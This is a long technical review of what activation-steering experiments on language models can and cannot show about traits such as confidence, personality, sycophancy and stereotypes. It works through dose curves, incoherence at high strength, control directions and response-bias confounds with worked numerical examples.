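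An experiment on confidence shows that even a near-perfect dose-response curve can establish little. Confidence isn't a personality trait, but the inference from steering takes the same form. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They steered the model along a "confidence" vector on 500 questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence, and its correlation with the dose was −0.99.

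Shifting the log-odds of abstaining by a constant amount per unit of dose almost guarantees such a correlation. The log-odds are 0.69 at one end of the range and −2.59 at the other. A straight line between these points gives −0.95 at zero dose, which is an abstention rate of 27.9%, close to the 28.2% observed without steering. Abstention rates read off this line at the eight doses tested also correlate with dose at −0.99. The observed curve is almost exactly what g = g₀ + αs predicts, and the formula gives the same prediction whatever the vector represents.

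To build the vector, the researchers ranked questions by the model's probability for its best real answer minus its probability for abstaining (option 5). They then subtracted the average activations on 25 low-margin questions from those on 25 high-margin ones. They used only questions the model had answered correctly and balanced which of the four answers it had chosen, so the vector shouldn't simply favour "2" over "3". But the probability of abstaining was 0.27 in the low-margin group and 0.12 in the high-margin group, so the vector could carry confidence, a push away from option 5, or some of each.

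Steering toward high confidence raised the probability of the best real answer and lowered that of abstaining. The rise is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probabilities must sum to one. Without steering, the best real answer averaged 0.37 and abstaining 0.25. If steering lowered abstaining to 0.10 and kept the four real answers in the same proportions, the best answer would rise to 0.44, even though the model would be no more confident about which of the four is right.

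The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67% of the effect to a redistribution of confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention. But they measure redistribution as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The model abstains exactly when option 5 is the most probable, so this measure nearly contains the outcome it is meant to explain. Most of the effect would pass through it even if the vector only suppressed the "5".

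Independent evidence suggests that Gemma represents confidence. When the task had no abstention option, a linear readout of the activations at the steered token explained up to 58% of the variance in the model's confidence. This confidence also predicted which questions the model would later decline to answer. So the vector probably does carry some confidence. To find out how much, researchers could apply it when the model has no option to abstain. A confidence vector should still concentrate probability on the best answer and raise the model's rating of its own certainty, whereas a vector that only suppresses option 5 should do neither.

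### Averages can rise while many items fall

If steering adds the same constant to every item's log-odds, every item should move the intended way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that many do not. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour, personality and attitudes, and measured how much steering changed each question's logit gap between the answer showing the trait and the other answer. Averaged across the sets, the gap moved in the intended direction, but it moved the other way on about a third of questions, which they call anti-steerable. This fraction ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

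A smooth average curve can easily hide questions that move backward. If each unit of dose raises the gap by 1 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on three, the average gap rises in a straight line, by 0.4 per unit. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, summarises steering with such a line, fitted to the average gap at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Its slope is a reasonable measure of overall control, but we can't tell from it whether a third of the questions are moving backward.

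Some answers may move backward even if the direction does represent a trait, because a question may measure the trait poorly or the model may interpret a statement differently from the person who wrote it. When half the questions move backward, it is much harder to claim that the direction makes the model's answers consistent with the trait. In the sets that steered worst, the differences between trait-showing and other activations also tended to point in scattered directions. Subtracting averages always yields a vector, even if the individual examples share no single direction.

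Braun and colleagues also extracted vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors performed similarly, but the cosine similarity between them (the dot product after rescaling to length one) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At 0.07, two vectors are almost perpendicular, so the model's position along one is nearly independent of its position along the other, and the two positions can't both be its level of the same trait. A researcher could not tell from comparable dose curves which vector, if either, corresponds to the trait.

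### Moving in the right direction and reaching the right score

A steering method can also move every score in the right direction without producing the amount of a trait that the researcher asked for. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) measured direction and amount separately for several methods of giving a model a Big Five profile, with each trait set between 0 and 100.

To test monotonicity, they varied one trait's target from 0 to 100 while holding the others at 50, and correlated the target with the model's questionnaire score. To test accuracy, they drew 25 random profiles and calculated the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the target and the model's score. A model that always answered at the midpoint would have an RMSE of about 28.9 for targets spread evenly over the range, because that is the targets' standard deviation (100/√12).

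| Model | Steering: correlation | Steering: RMSE | FATE-5: correlation | FATE-5: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 28.8 | 0.99 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 28.6 | 0.99 | 8.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.78 | 26.8 | 0.98 | 12.4 |

In Gemma and OLMo, steering produced a fairly strong correlation but was hardly more accurate than ignoring the requested profile. For example, if the obtained score were always 45 plus one tenth of the target, the correlation would be 1.0, but a request for 0 would yield 45, a request for 100 would yield 55, and the RMSE would be 26.

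Part of the steering method's error may be poor calibration. The method converted each target into a coefficient by a fixed linear rule, with one overall strength for all five traits. A better rule could reduce the error without changing the directions. *Persona Dosing* (2026) takes this approach, using a controller to convert a requested intensity into an amount of steering. In one example, Qwen3-8B's replies to a leading question about modern architecture go from calling the question "nuanced" to "Oh, absolutely!", and their sycophancy scores rise from 0 to 78.4. The requested intensity for the reply that scored 0 was 20, though a single reply doesn't test average accuracy.

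FATE-5 trains a small network to turn the five target scores into an artificial prompt, rather than steering along an extracted direction. The training partly rewards questionnaire answers that match the target. Cho and colleagues tested it on two questionnaires that they had kept out of training, so it had not memorised the items. But it had been trained to agree with forward-keyed statements and disagree with reverse-keyed ones by the right amounts. Its low error in recovering the target scores shows precise control over questionnaire answers, and a model could have that control without having the trait.

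How the model behaves when something ordinary changes its state is a better standard than a requested number. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, compared steering with a writing task that psychologists use to induce emotions. Llama-3.1-8B played 100 survey respondents. In one condition, each respondent wrote about an occasion for gratitude before rating their feelings. In another, Fan replaced the writing with steering along a gratitude direction derived from texts that people had written for the same task.

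Ratings of gratitude rose steadily with dose and, at about 2.7, matched the effect of the writing task. Ratings of elevation, a related uplifted feeling, were close to the task's effect at a dose of 1.8 and exceeded it at 2.5, so no single dose clearly reproduced both effects. Part of the mismatch comes from leaving out the writing task during steering, because omitting it raised elevation ratings even without steering.

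A second experiment, on feelings of control, avoids that problem. Fan steered toward being in control and compared the answers with those to the same prompt without steering. Steering increased the sense of control but also reduced the respondents' desire for predictability. Writing about control, the ordinary manipulation, had no reliable effect on that desire, so the direction evidently does something the manipulation doesn't. A curve for the sense of control alone would not have shown this difference. The difference is unsurprising because Fan averaged over the instructions as well as the stories when extracting the vector, which therefore mixes the feeling with the topic and the wording of the task.

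### What a dose curve does rule out

A reproducible dose curve is good evidence that the direction affects the answers in that model, on those prompts, because a chance difference between two conditions is unlikely to explain it. A curve that rises for positive doses and falls for negative ones is also evidence against general damage to the computation, since there is no obvious reason the effect of damage would reverse with the sign of the dose. The case against general damage is considerably stronger if random directions at matched doses don't change the answers.

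It helps to measure more than the behaviour the trait is supposed to change. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that increasing the dose of a "persistence" vector steadily reduced how often the model asked the user a question. The model did not take other actions instead at any dose, so a researcher who counted only the questions could wrongly conclude that it was becoming more persistent. The vector for risk calibration behaved in the same way.

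*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that controls for several other explanations of a shift in choices. The model chose between two tasks while the researchers added a preference vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. They ran every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first option could not explain the result. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well on pairs with one harmful and one benign task as on other pairs, so it probably did not simply encode harmlessness.

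One of the study's results also departs from the simple logistic curve. When both tasks were benign and the researchers steered only one, a strong negative push controlled the choice completely, while a positive push gave only a small boost. If each unit of dose added a fixed amount to the logit gap, equal pushes in opposite directions would move the gap equally far. Unless the model already strongly favoured the steered tasks, the asymmetry must come from how later layers use the vector. This departure is more useful for finding out what the vector does than a logistic curve, which almost any direction can produce.

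## What does incoherence at high strength show?

The model still answers the questions at strengths where its answers level off, but as the strength keeps rising, it eventually repeats words, ignores the question or writes strings that aren't English. The coherent range is the set of strengths below that point, where the answers are still valid and intelligible. Almost any direction breaks the text at a high enough strength, so a breakdown above this range does not show that the direction never represented a trait, and a peak in the trait score at a moderate strength does not show that it did.

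### Why a large push damages the text

Training fits each layer to the activations that earlier layers produce from ordinary text. It does little to determine how a layer responds to activations far outside that range, which researchers call off-distribution. The layer's output may then have little connection to the prompt. The damage accumulates because each new token depends on the text the model has already written, including any bad words. In many experiments, the researcher also adds the direction again at every new token.

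Rescaling makes this worse because a longer push shrinks the original activation more. If the push is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long, the original activation keeps only 1/√(1 + r²) of its size once the model has rescaled the sum to the old length. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, steered a Qwen model at doses from 0.23 to 1.39 times the average activation length. The formula gives 97% at the lowest of these doses, 73% at 0.93 and 58% at 1.39. The original activation includes whatever the model has represented about the question, so shrinking it should make replies drift off topic as well as become garbled.

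*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the steering strength for each input according to where it lay in the distribution of activations, and the text stayed coherent. The off-distribution explanation predicts this result, but so does almost any other explanation, because steering less strongly on some inputs should do less damage.

### Trait scores rise and then fall

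Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours, which included personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, punctuation habits and impersonating Marie Curie. The rise and fall in trait expression mentioned earlier is known as an inverted U. The peak came at a low or moderate coefficient, and coherence and relevance approached zero at large ones. (*What Can We Actually Steer?* is a later version of the same study, not independent evidence of this pattern.)

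Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0 compared with roughly 80. The steering averages cover all trials, so they don't show how coherent the text was at the strength where the trait peaked. The study's results also don't show clearly which behaviours hold up best under strong steering. Personality traits peaked lower than personas such as the pirate when the researchers varied the coefficient, but scored much higher (90.8 compared with 67.1) when they compared steering with prompting.

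*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes a series of replies that show what the judge model's scores mean. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to be funny, asked it how to recycle household items, and steered it further toward humour.

| Coefficient | Humour score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
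| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The unsteered reply jokes about plastic bottles that start a new life as a park bench. At strength 2.5, the reply is mostly the word "like", yet the judge still gives it 55.9 for humour. The trait score for broken text therefore depends heavily on how the judge scores nonsense, and so does the falling half of the inverted U, where trait scores drop as strength increases.

### Does the damage come from the trait or the method?

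In Bas and Novak's comparison, prompting gave personality scores nearly as high as steering did, and its replies were much more coherent on average across the 50 behaviours. This counts against the idea that having a lot of a trait itself makes replies incoherent, because in that case any method that produced as much of the trait would make them just as incoherent.

Izawa and colleagues tested this by steering only a few attention heads and comparing the results with steering the whole residual stream. Each layer has a few dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens, and adds their combined output to the residual stream. To choose which heads to steer, they computed a difference in means for each head's output and looked for the heads that contributed most to the overall persona direction. In Llama-3.1-8B the same three heads stood out for all six personas, and in Qwen2.5-7B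 another three did for nearly all of them.

To compare methods at similar levels of damage, they calculated the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this score was 60.7 when they steered the three heads and 17.8 when they steered the residual stream at the end of the layer. They tested twelve conditions per model, with each persona either amplified or suppressed. Steering the heads worked best in eleven conditions in Qwen and nine in Llama.

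So the model can express considerably more of the trait for the same loss of coherence, and the method must cause much of the damage. Izawa and colleagues attribute this damage to noise that the vector picks up from the residual stream, which carries information about everything the model is processing. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives a similar explanation: an incidental topic or writing style enters the activations along with the intended concept and degrades the text.

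Bas and Novak's results on the amount of extraction data fit this account. When they built a vector for a vegan persona from more examples, the text stayed coherent up to a higher coefficient. The persona was the same, but the vector presumably contained less random error. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a third.

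Some of the damage may still depend on what the researcher amplifies. Steering the three heads delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and steering another site worked better for the harmful personas in Llama. Text also broke down sooner when Izawa and colleagues pushed toward an extreme persona than toward a neutral one. An extreme persona is further from how the model normally writes, so we would expect this difference if leaving the usual range of activations causes the damage.

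### Why neither inference works

Incoherence at high strength is very weak evidence about whether a trait causes a model's answers, because a large enough push along any direction should break the text. The argument that it counts against a real trait assumes that pushing such a trait harder would produce more extreme answers rather than nonsense. But a variable can control an outcome within its normal range and cause general failure far outside it. Insulin, for example, regulates blood sugar, and an overdose can put a person in a coma.

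The strength at which the text becomes incoherent is more informative than the incoherence itself. If the text breaks down while h·d is still within the range that ordinary prompts produce, that would count against the trait interpretation, because the model writes coherently at those values without steering. This evidence would not be decisive, since steering might have combined an ordinary value of h·d with other features that rarely occur with it.

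The argument from a peak fails because two unrelated processes can together produce one. For example, the earlier direction adds 0.5 to the logit gap per unit of dose, so agreement among intelligible answers rises with dose, while the share of answers that are intelligible may fall. If researchers count broken answers as not agreeing, the measured agreement rate is the product of these two rates, which can rise and then fall.

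| Dose | Agreement among intelligible answers | Share intelligible | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The measured rate peaks near a strength of 4, although the direction is the same at every strength. A direction that only made the word "agree" more likely would give the same curve.

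Vo and colleagues observed a peak of this kind while studying whether a preference for owls persists when models train on one another's output. They steered an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B and counted how often it mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. One of their directions came from questions that express no preference. It was the difference between activations on ten questions about owls, such as what owls eat, and ten questions about other things.

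Without steering, the model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. At doses of 0.46, 0.70 and 0.93 times the activation length, it mentioned them in 67%, 66% and 14% of answers. The researchers explain that the rate fell at the highest dose because the output had become too degraded to match the keyword search. Judged by mention rate alone, the two lower doses look about equally good, but 23% of the owl answers they graded were degraded at the lowest dose and 97% at the middle one.

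### Setting the coherent range

Researchers should decide which doses to keep using a rule that does not depend on the trait score. Vo and colleagues discarded a dose if the average reply was less than half as long as without steering, or if the proportion of alphabetic characters had dropped by more than 0.15. Because the rule applies to a whole dose, nobody picks out individual answers. It excluded the directions taken from their owl-trained models at 1.39 times the activation length, and none at 0.93 times.

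The rule also lets degraded answers through. It passed the direction built from questions about owls at 0.70, when nearly all its owl answers were degraded, and again at 0.93, when replies were about 0.55 times their normal length, just above the cutoff. Broken text also sometimes gets longer, which a rule with only a lower limit on length would miss. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)* reports that one way of steering toward compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while two others kept them at or below the baseline length.

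Another possible measure is perplexity, which is high when the unsteered model assigns the steered text low probability. It did not reliably track coherence in Izawa and colleagues' experiments, probably because endless repetition is easy to predict. A judge model's coherence score tracks it more closely. Three human raters agreed with the judge on 91.7% of pairs, but these comparisons were easy because each pair contained one text the judge had scored above 80 and one it had scored between 10 and 30.

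Multiple-choice tests can be particularly misleading about whether a steered model is working normally. Izawa and colleagues gave their steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Except when they steered toward hallucination, scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at doses where free text had become incoherent. Choosing an option takes a single token, so errors can't accumulate. Personality questionnaires have the same format, so a full set of valid ratings doesn't show that the model is working normally. Researchers should check free text at the same dose, separately for each model and direction.

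### How discarding answers can create a shift

Even at a strength that passes the rule, some answers may be invalid, and dropping them can change the average even if none of the valid answers has changed. Suppose a model rates an extraversion item under 100 prompts, answering "4" to half and "2" to the rest. Steering doesn't change which rating the model favors under any prompt, but it garbles 10 of the 4s and 30 of the 2s, perhaps because the prompts that led to a "2" were longer or more complicated. Dropping the garbled answers raises the average from 3 to about 3.3.

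| | Fours | Twos | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 50 | 50 | 3.00 |
| Garbled by the push | 10 | 30 | – |
| Valid answers that remain | 40 | 20 | 3.33 |

The model seems to have become a third of a point more extraverted. A random direction that garbled five answers of each kind would leave the mean at 3.00, so the trait direction would appear to have a larger effect than its control.

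One remedy is to compare the same prompts with and without steering. The 60 prompts with valid answers already averaged 3.33 before steering, so this comparison shows no shift. Another is to report how far the missing answers could move the result. If all 40 had been "1", the mean would be 2.4, and if all had been "5", it would be 4.0. That range includes the original 3.0, so the valid answers alone can't establish a change. The same problem arises when researchers rescale the token probabilities of "1" to "5" to sum to one, because this discards the probability of every other token.

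The judging step can also exclude replies selectively. Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing, along with replies for which the judge put less than a quarter of its probability on a numerical score. A model that refuses to deceive someone shows little deception, so leaving out the refusal can raise the average deception score.

Vo and colleagues found such a bias in their own grading. One judge model graded all 960 replies in a set, but another graded only 676. A separate automatic check found that 27.1% of the replies the second judge skipped were broken, compared with 14.3% of those it graded. About 18% of all 960 were broken, so the second judge graded a cleaner sample than the full set. The researchers did not report degradation rates from that judge.

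### What control directions rule out

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. If it changes the answers as much as the trait direction does, the vector's length is enough to explain the change. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents, and it may have little effect on later layers. Checking that the trait direction has a larger effect than a random vector is therefore a fairly weak test.

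A decoy direction is a stricter control because researchers build it the same way as the trait direction but leave out the contrast of interest. Vo and colleagues made an owl–dolphin direction by subtracting a direction for dolphins from one for owls. For the decoy, they subtracted one dolphin direction from another built from a different set of questions. When the added vector was nearly as long as the activation itself, an automatic check found broken output in 17.0% of replies with the owl–dolphin direction and 16.2% with the decoy. In the main steering experiment, the model mentioned owls in up to 96% of answers with the owl–dolphin direction and at most 1.3% with the decoy. Damaging the text is evidently not enough to make the model mention owls.

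At the same strength, adding the direction built only from owl questions made 80.2% of replies incoherent. The three added vectors were equally long, so length alone doesn't determine how many replies become incoherent. Later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others, in which case a direction that causes unusually high incoherence could be one the model uses heavily.

Sham contrasts are also useful when researchers measure a position along a direction instead of steering with it. Researchers make them by splitting activations from neutral text into two halves and subtracting one half's average from the other's, which gives a direction with no intended content. Models that had indirectly acquired the owl preference scored between 11.8 and 14.3 along the owl–dolphin direction. These scores are weak evidence of the preference, because the same models scored 11.7 to 12.2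 along the decoy direction, and the cutoff for the top 5% of sham contrasts was between 9.1 and 13.0.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested whether a learned direction affects factual accuracy more than a random direction or an orthogonal one. They trained a classifier to distinguish activations on correct and incorrect answers, and used its weights as the learned direction. They then steered Qwen2-7B on 617 new questions about common misconceptions, adding or subtracting up to a quarter of the average activation length. Between the two extremes, the learned direction changed the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, from 61% to 52%. The random direction changed it by −0.8 points and the orthogonal one by −0.3, and neither change differed reliably from zero.

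The result is good evidence that the learned direction has an effect that adding an arbitrary vector of that size doesn't. But using both controls adds little to using one, because they were almost the same vector. The researchers made the orthogonal direction by removing from the random vector its component along the learned one, and in the model's 3,584 dimensions that component is typically only about 2% of the vector's length.

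In Gemma-2-2B, one of the five other models in the study, the learned direction changed the error rate by +2.8 points, a smaller change than the random control (−3.1) or the orthogonal one (−4.5) produced. The study subtracts the orthogonal effect from the learned one and reports a 7.3-point difference in favour of the learned direction. But the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. If the researchers had drawn the opposite vector, the orthogonal effect would have been +4.5 and the difference −1.7. Only the size of a control's effect matters here, and estimating it takes several random vectors, such as the eight that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

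## Does the direction change the trait or the tendency to pick an answer?

Suppose an "extraversion" direction passes the checks described so far, and adding it raises the model's rating of "I am the life of the party" from 3 to 4. The increase could still come from response bias rather than the trait. Psychologists have a simple way to separate the two.

### Splitting a rating into trait and bias

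Meyer and colleagues write each rating as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale) and θ is the respondent's trait level. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, b is the response bias, and ε is noise. A respondent with θ = 4 and no bias answers about 4 on forward-keyed items and about 2 on reverse-keyed ones, and a positive bias raises both answers.

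Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean raw rating on forward-keyed items and R the mean raw rating on reverse-keyed ones, then F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

By the same equations, the means F and R correlate negatively across a group of respondents if people differ mainly in the trait, since those with a high F have a low R, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences, where ρ is this correlation.

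Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16% of the differences between people and 81 to 90% of those between models. The models' correlations stayed positive after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the results.

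Some of the 56 models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias is not simply acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey research that estimates this tendency at around 10%.

### Applying the model to a dose

Meyer and colleagues studied each model in its default state, without steering. Applying their equations to steered models extends their work in a way they have not tested. It involves treating one model at each dose as a separate respondent and calculating both estimates for each dose.

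Take a model that averages 3.4 on forward-keyed items and 2.6 on reverse-keyed ones, and three possible results of steering it:

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Trait shift | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Pure bias | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Half of each | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

In all three cases, steering raises the mean score on forward-keyed items by 0.8, to 4.2. A researcher who used only these items could not tell which case had occurred.

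Reverse-scoring removes only part of the bias when a questionnaire has too few reverse-keyed items. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, 16 of them reverse-keyed. If steering raised agreement by one point on every item, the plain average after reverse-scoring would rise by (28 − 16)/44, or 0.27 points. On DOSPERT, which has no reverse-keyed items, the average would rise by the full point.

This may matter for one result from Kocielnik and colleagues. Their directions from task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, moved DOSPERT scores by a median of 33.4 times the spread of random directions, but Big Five scores by only 6.9 times. They attribute the difference to DOSPERT's direct questions about risk. A direction that made the model favor high numbers, whatever the question, would also move DOSPERT more. But keying can't fully explain the difference, because directions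 built from descriptions of people did not show the same contrast between the two questionnaires. Every family of directions that moved self-reports also kept about 65% of its effect after the researchers removed shortcut directions, including ones for response format.

A rise in the trait estimate means only that forward-keyed ratings rose relative to reverse-keyed ones. A model describing an extravert would also produce this change, as would social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Meyer and colleagues point out that social desirability would appear in the trait term because people generally want to seem agreeable and not neurotic. A direction for "presents itself favourably" could therefore be mistaken for an agreeableness direction. It should also lower neuroticism scores, so measuring several traits at once makes this mistake less likely.

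### Floors, ceilings and cautious answers

The separation assumes that every rating can shift by the full amount, which fails near the ends of the scale. Suppose a model answers as an introvert, with a forward mean of 1.4 and a reverse mean of 4.6, and steering adds one point of agreement without changing the trait. The forward mean rises to 2.4, but the reverse mean can only reach 5.0, the top of the scale. The trait estimate rises from 1.4 to 1.7, an apparent gain in extraversion that comes entirely from bias. If the model starts as an extravert, with means of 4.6 and 1.4, the same steering raises them to 5.0 and 2.4, and the trait estimate falls by 0.3.

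The formulas also mismeasure real changes in the trait. A model with a forward mean of 4.6 and a reverse mean of 3.0 has a trait estimate of 3.8 and a bias estimate of 0.8. Raising its trait by one point would lower the reverse mean to 2.0, but the forward mean can rise only to 5.0. The estimates become 4.5 and 0.5, as if the trait had risen by only 0.7 and the bias had fallen by 0.3. When the mean for one kind of item can't move, the formulas attribute half of any change in the other mean to the trait and half to bias, whatever caused it.

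An average well inside the scale doesn't rule this out, since a mean of 4.2 may come from some items already at 5 and others at 3. Logit gaps avoid the problem. If steering raises the log-odds of agreeing by 2.0 on forward-keyed items and lowers them by 0.4 on reverse-keyed ones, the trait part is (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 and the bias part is (2.0 − 0.4)/2 = 0.8.

The formulas also have no term for a preference for extreme answers. Doubling every rating's distance from the midpoint changes means of 3.4 and 2.6 to 3.8 and 2.2, which the formulas count as a trait shift with no bias. Starting the language model on the other side of the midpoint would reveal this error. If a prompt first brings the means to 2.6 and 3.4, a push toward extreme answers changes them to 2.2 and 3.8, so the model looks more introverted. An extraversion direction, however, should raise the trait estimate from either starting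 point.

A preference for the midpoint can instead make a trait seem to weaken. A similar effect appears in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". On these questions, the stereotype score is the rate at which the model names a group, multiplied by how far those answers lean toward the stereotype. A model can therefore lower its score just by naming a group less often.

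Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, separated the two factors. They used the difference in activations between stereotyped and other answers as the direction, and subtracted eight times the activations' component along it. This reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, whereas zero ablation would subtract it only once. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell in all 11 categories of question. For religion, it fell only from 0.075 to 0.072, while the rate of naming a group fell from 85% to 49%. The lean among answers that named a group, which is the score divided by that rate, therefore grew from 0.089 to 0.148.

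In Llama-3.2-3B they found nearly the reverse. The answer rate hardly changed, and on questions where the context settles the answer, the measure of stereotyped preference fell in all six categories tested. So the same method can change a preference in one model and mostly change the willingness to answer in another. On a questionnaire, the closest choice to "unknown" is "3". The Big Five score that Kocielnik and colleagues use leaves out the midpoint, so a greater preference for "3" doesn't change the score unless the other ratings shift relative to one another.

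### The Jungian sweeps

The trait-plus-bias equations are especially useful for *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* because its scoring rule counts the two kinds of item unequally. The study covers eight "functions" from a personality theory based on Carl Jung's work: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. Psychologists dispute the theory, but the study uses its functions only as labels.

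The researchers had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character on the eight functions with a questionnaire. For each function, they took the ten highest and ten lowest scorers and averaged the model's activations while it answered five open questions in character. The difference between the two groups' averages gave the direction for that function. They then steered three small models with these directions, without role-play. They increased the steering strength in steps, measured as a fraction of the activation length, and stopped when fewer than 80% of runs produced a readable answer sheet.

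If P is the average rating on statements that count toward a function and N the average on statements that count against it, the score is

score = 100 × (0.7P + 0.3(6 − N) − 1)/4

If a model agrees one point more with every statement, the weighted sum rises by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which adds 10 points to the score with no change in the trait. A trait shift that raises P by one point and lowers N by one point adds 25. A model that gave every statement the same rating would score 30 if that rating were 1 and 70 if it were 5.

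Steering moved all eight scores on all three models. Extraverted feeling, which concerns harmony in a group, had the widest range. Its score on Llama-3.1-8B ran from 39.7 to 92.4. It was 81.6 before steering. The narrowest range on that model was 11.6 points, and no range on Qwen3-8B was wider than 25. The researchers take these results as evidence that the functions correspond to steerable directions.

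Steering mostly lowered the scores. No function on any model rose more than 10.8 points above its starting score, which the researchers attribute to the high starting scores. Response bias would produce the same asymmetry. Suppose P is 4.4 and N is 2.0 before steering, which gives a score of 82. A push that lowers every rating by up to three points takes P to 1.4 and N to its floor of 1, and the score drops to 37. A push toward agreement raises the score only to 88, when P reaches 5, because after that only N can rise, which lowers the score. A direction without any trait content could therefore produce scores from 37 to 88, close to the observed range of 40 to 92.

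The starting values of P and N in this example are invented, and other values would give a different range. The published ranges don't show whether bias contributed, because many pairs of P and N give the same score. Reporting the two averages separately at each dose would largely answer the question.

Even a real separation of P and N would be hard to interpret here, because many statements that count against a function describe faults. One for extraverted feeling reads, "Under stress, you become coldly critical and find fault with everyone around you." A model that claims good qualities and denies bad ones will therefore score high on every function. Before steering, Llama scored at least 74.7 on all eight, including pairs that the theory treats as opposed.

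The study also extracted a single direction for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition together, and this direction moved both scores on Llama. This is a weaker test of joint control than it seems, because a change in the model's general tendency to agree would also move both scores.

### What happens to agreement with true statements?

Researchers can also want to change a tendency to agree, as with sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. A direction that reduces sycophancy may do so by reducing all agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by having the user state an opinion and, in a separate conversation, its opposite. A model that agrees with both statements on a matter of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, is following the user, but on a matter of fact one of the statements is true and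 agreeing with it is correct.

The two statements work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. Half the difference measures the model's own opinion. Half the sum would be a nuisance in a personality test, but here it contains the sycophancy being tested. Statements about matters of taste can't separate sycophancy from a general habit of saying yes, so the test depends on the factual statements.

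Buchan took the model's average activation before disagreeing, subtracted its average before agreeing, and added the difference at layer 8. On the seven topics where the unsteered model usually agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. Before steering, the two rates were similar, at 93% and 96%. In a separate test of different doses, the model still agreed with 72% of true statements and 9% of the sycophantic items at the strongest dose that left its output coherent.

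The direction therefore affects more than sycophancy. Buchan also concludes that it does not push the model uniformly toward disagreement, because the two kinds of agreement started at similar rates but fell by very different amounts. A random direction produced a difference of only 7.3 percentage points between them, compared with 74.6 for the real one.

Items with similar starting rates can have very different logit gaps, which weakens the argument based on those rates. An item with a logit gap of 3 in favour of "yes" gets agreement 95% of the time, and one with a gap of 8 gets it 99.97% of the time. These rates are hard to tell apart with 20 sampled answers. Subtracting 5 from both gaps lowers the first rate to 12% but the second only to 95%. If the model is much surer that the Earth is round than that cats are better than dogs, an equal push towards "no" on both items could produce most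 of the observed difference. The random direction doesn't rule this out, because it may push much less on both.

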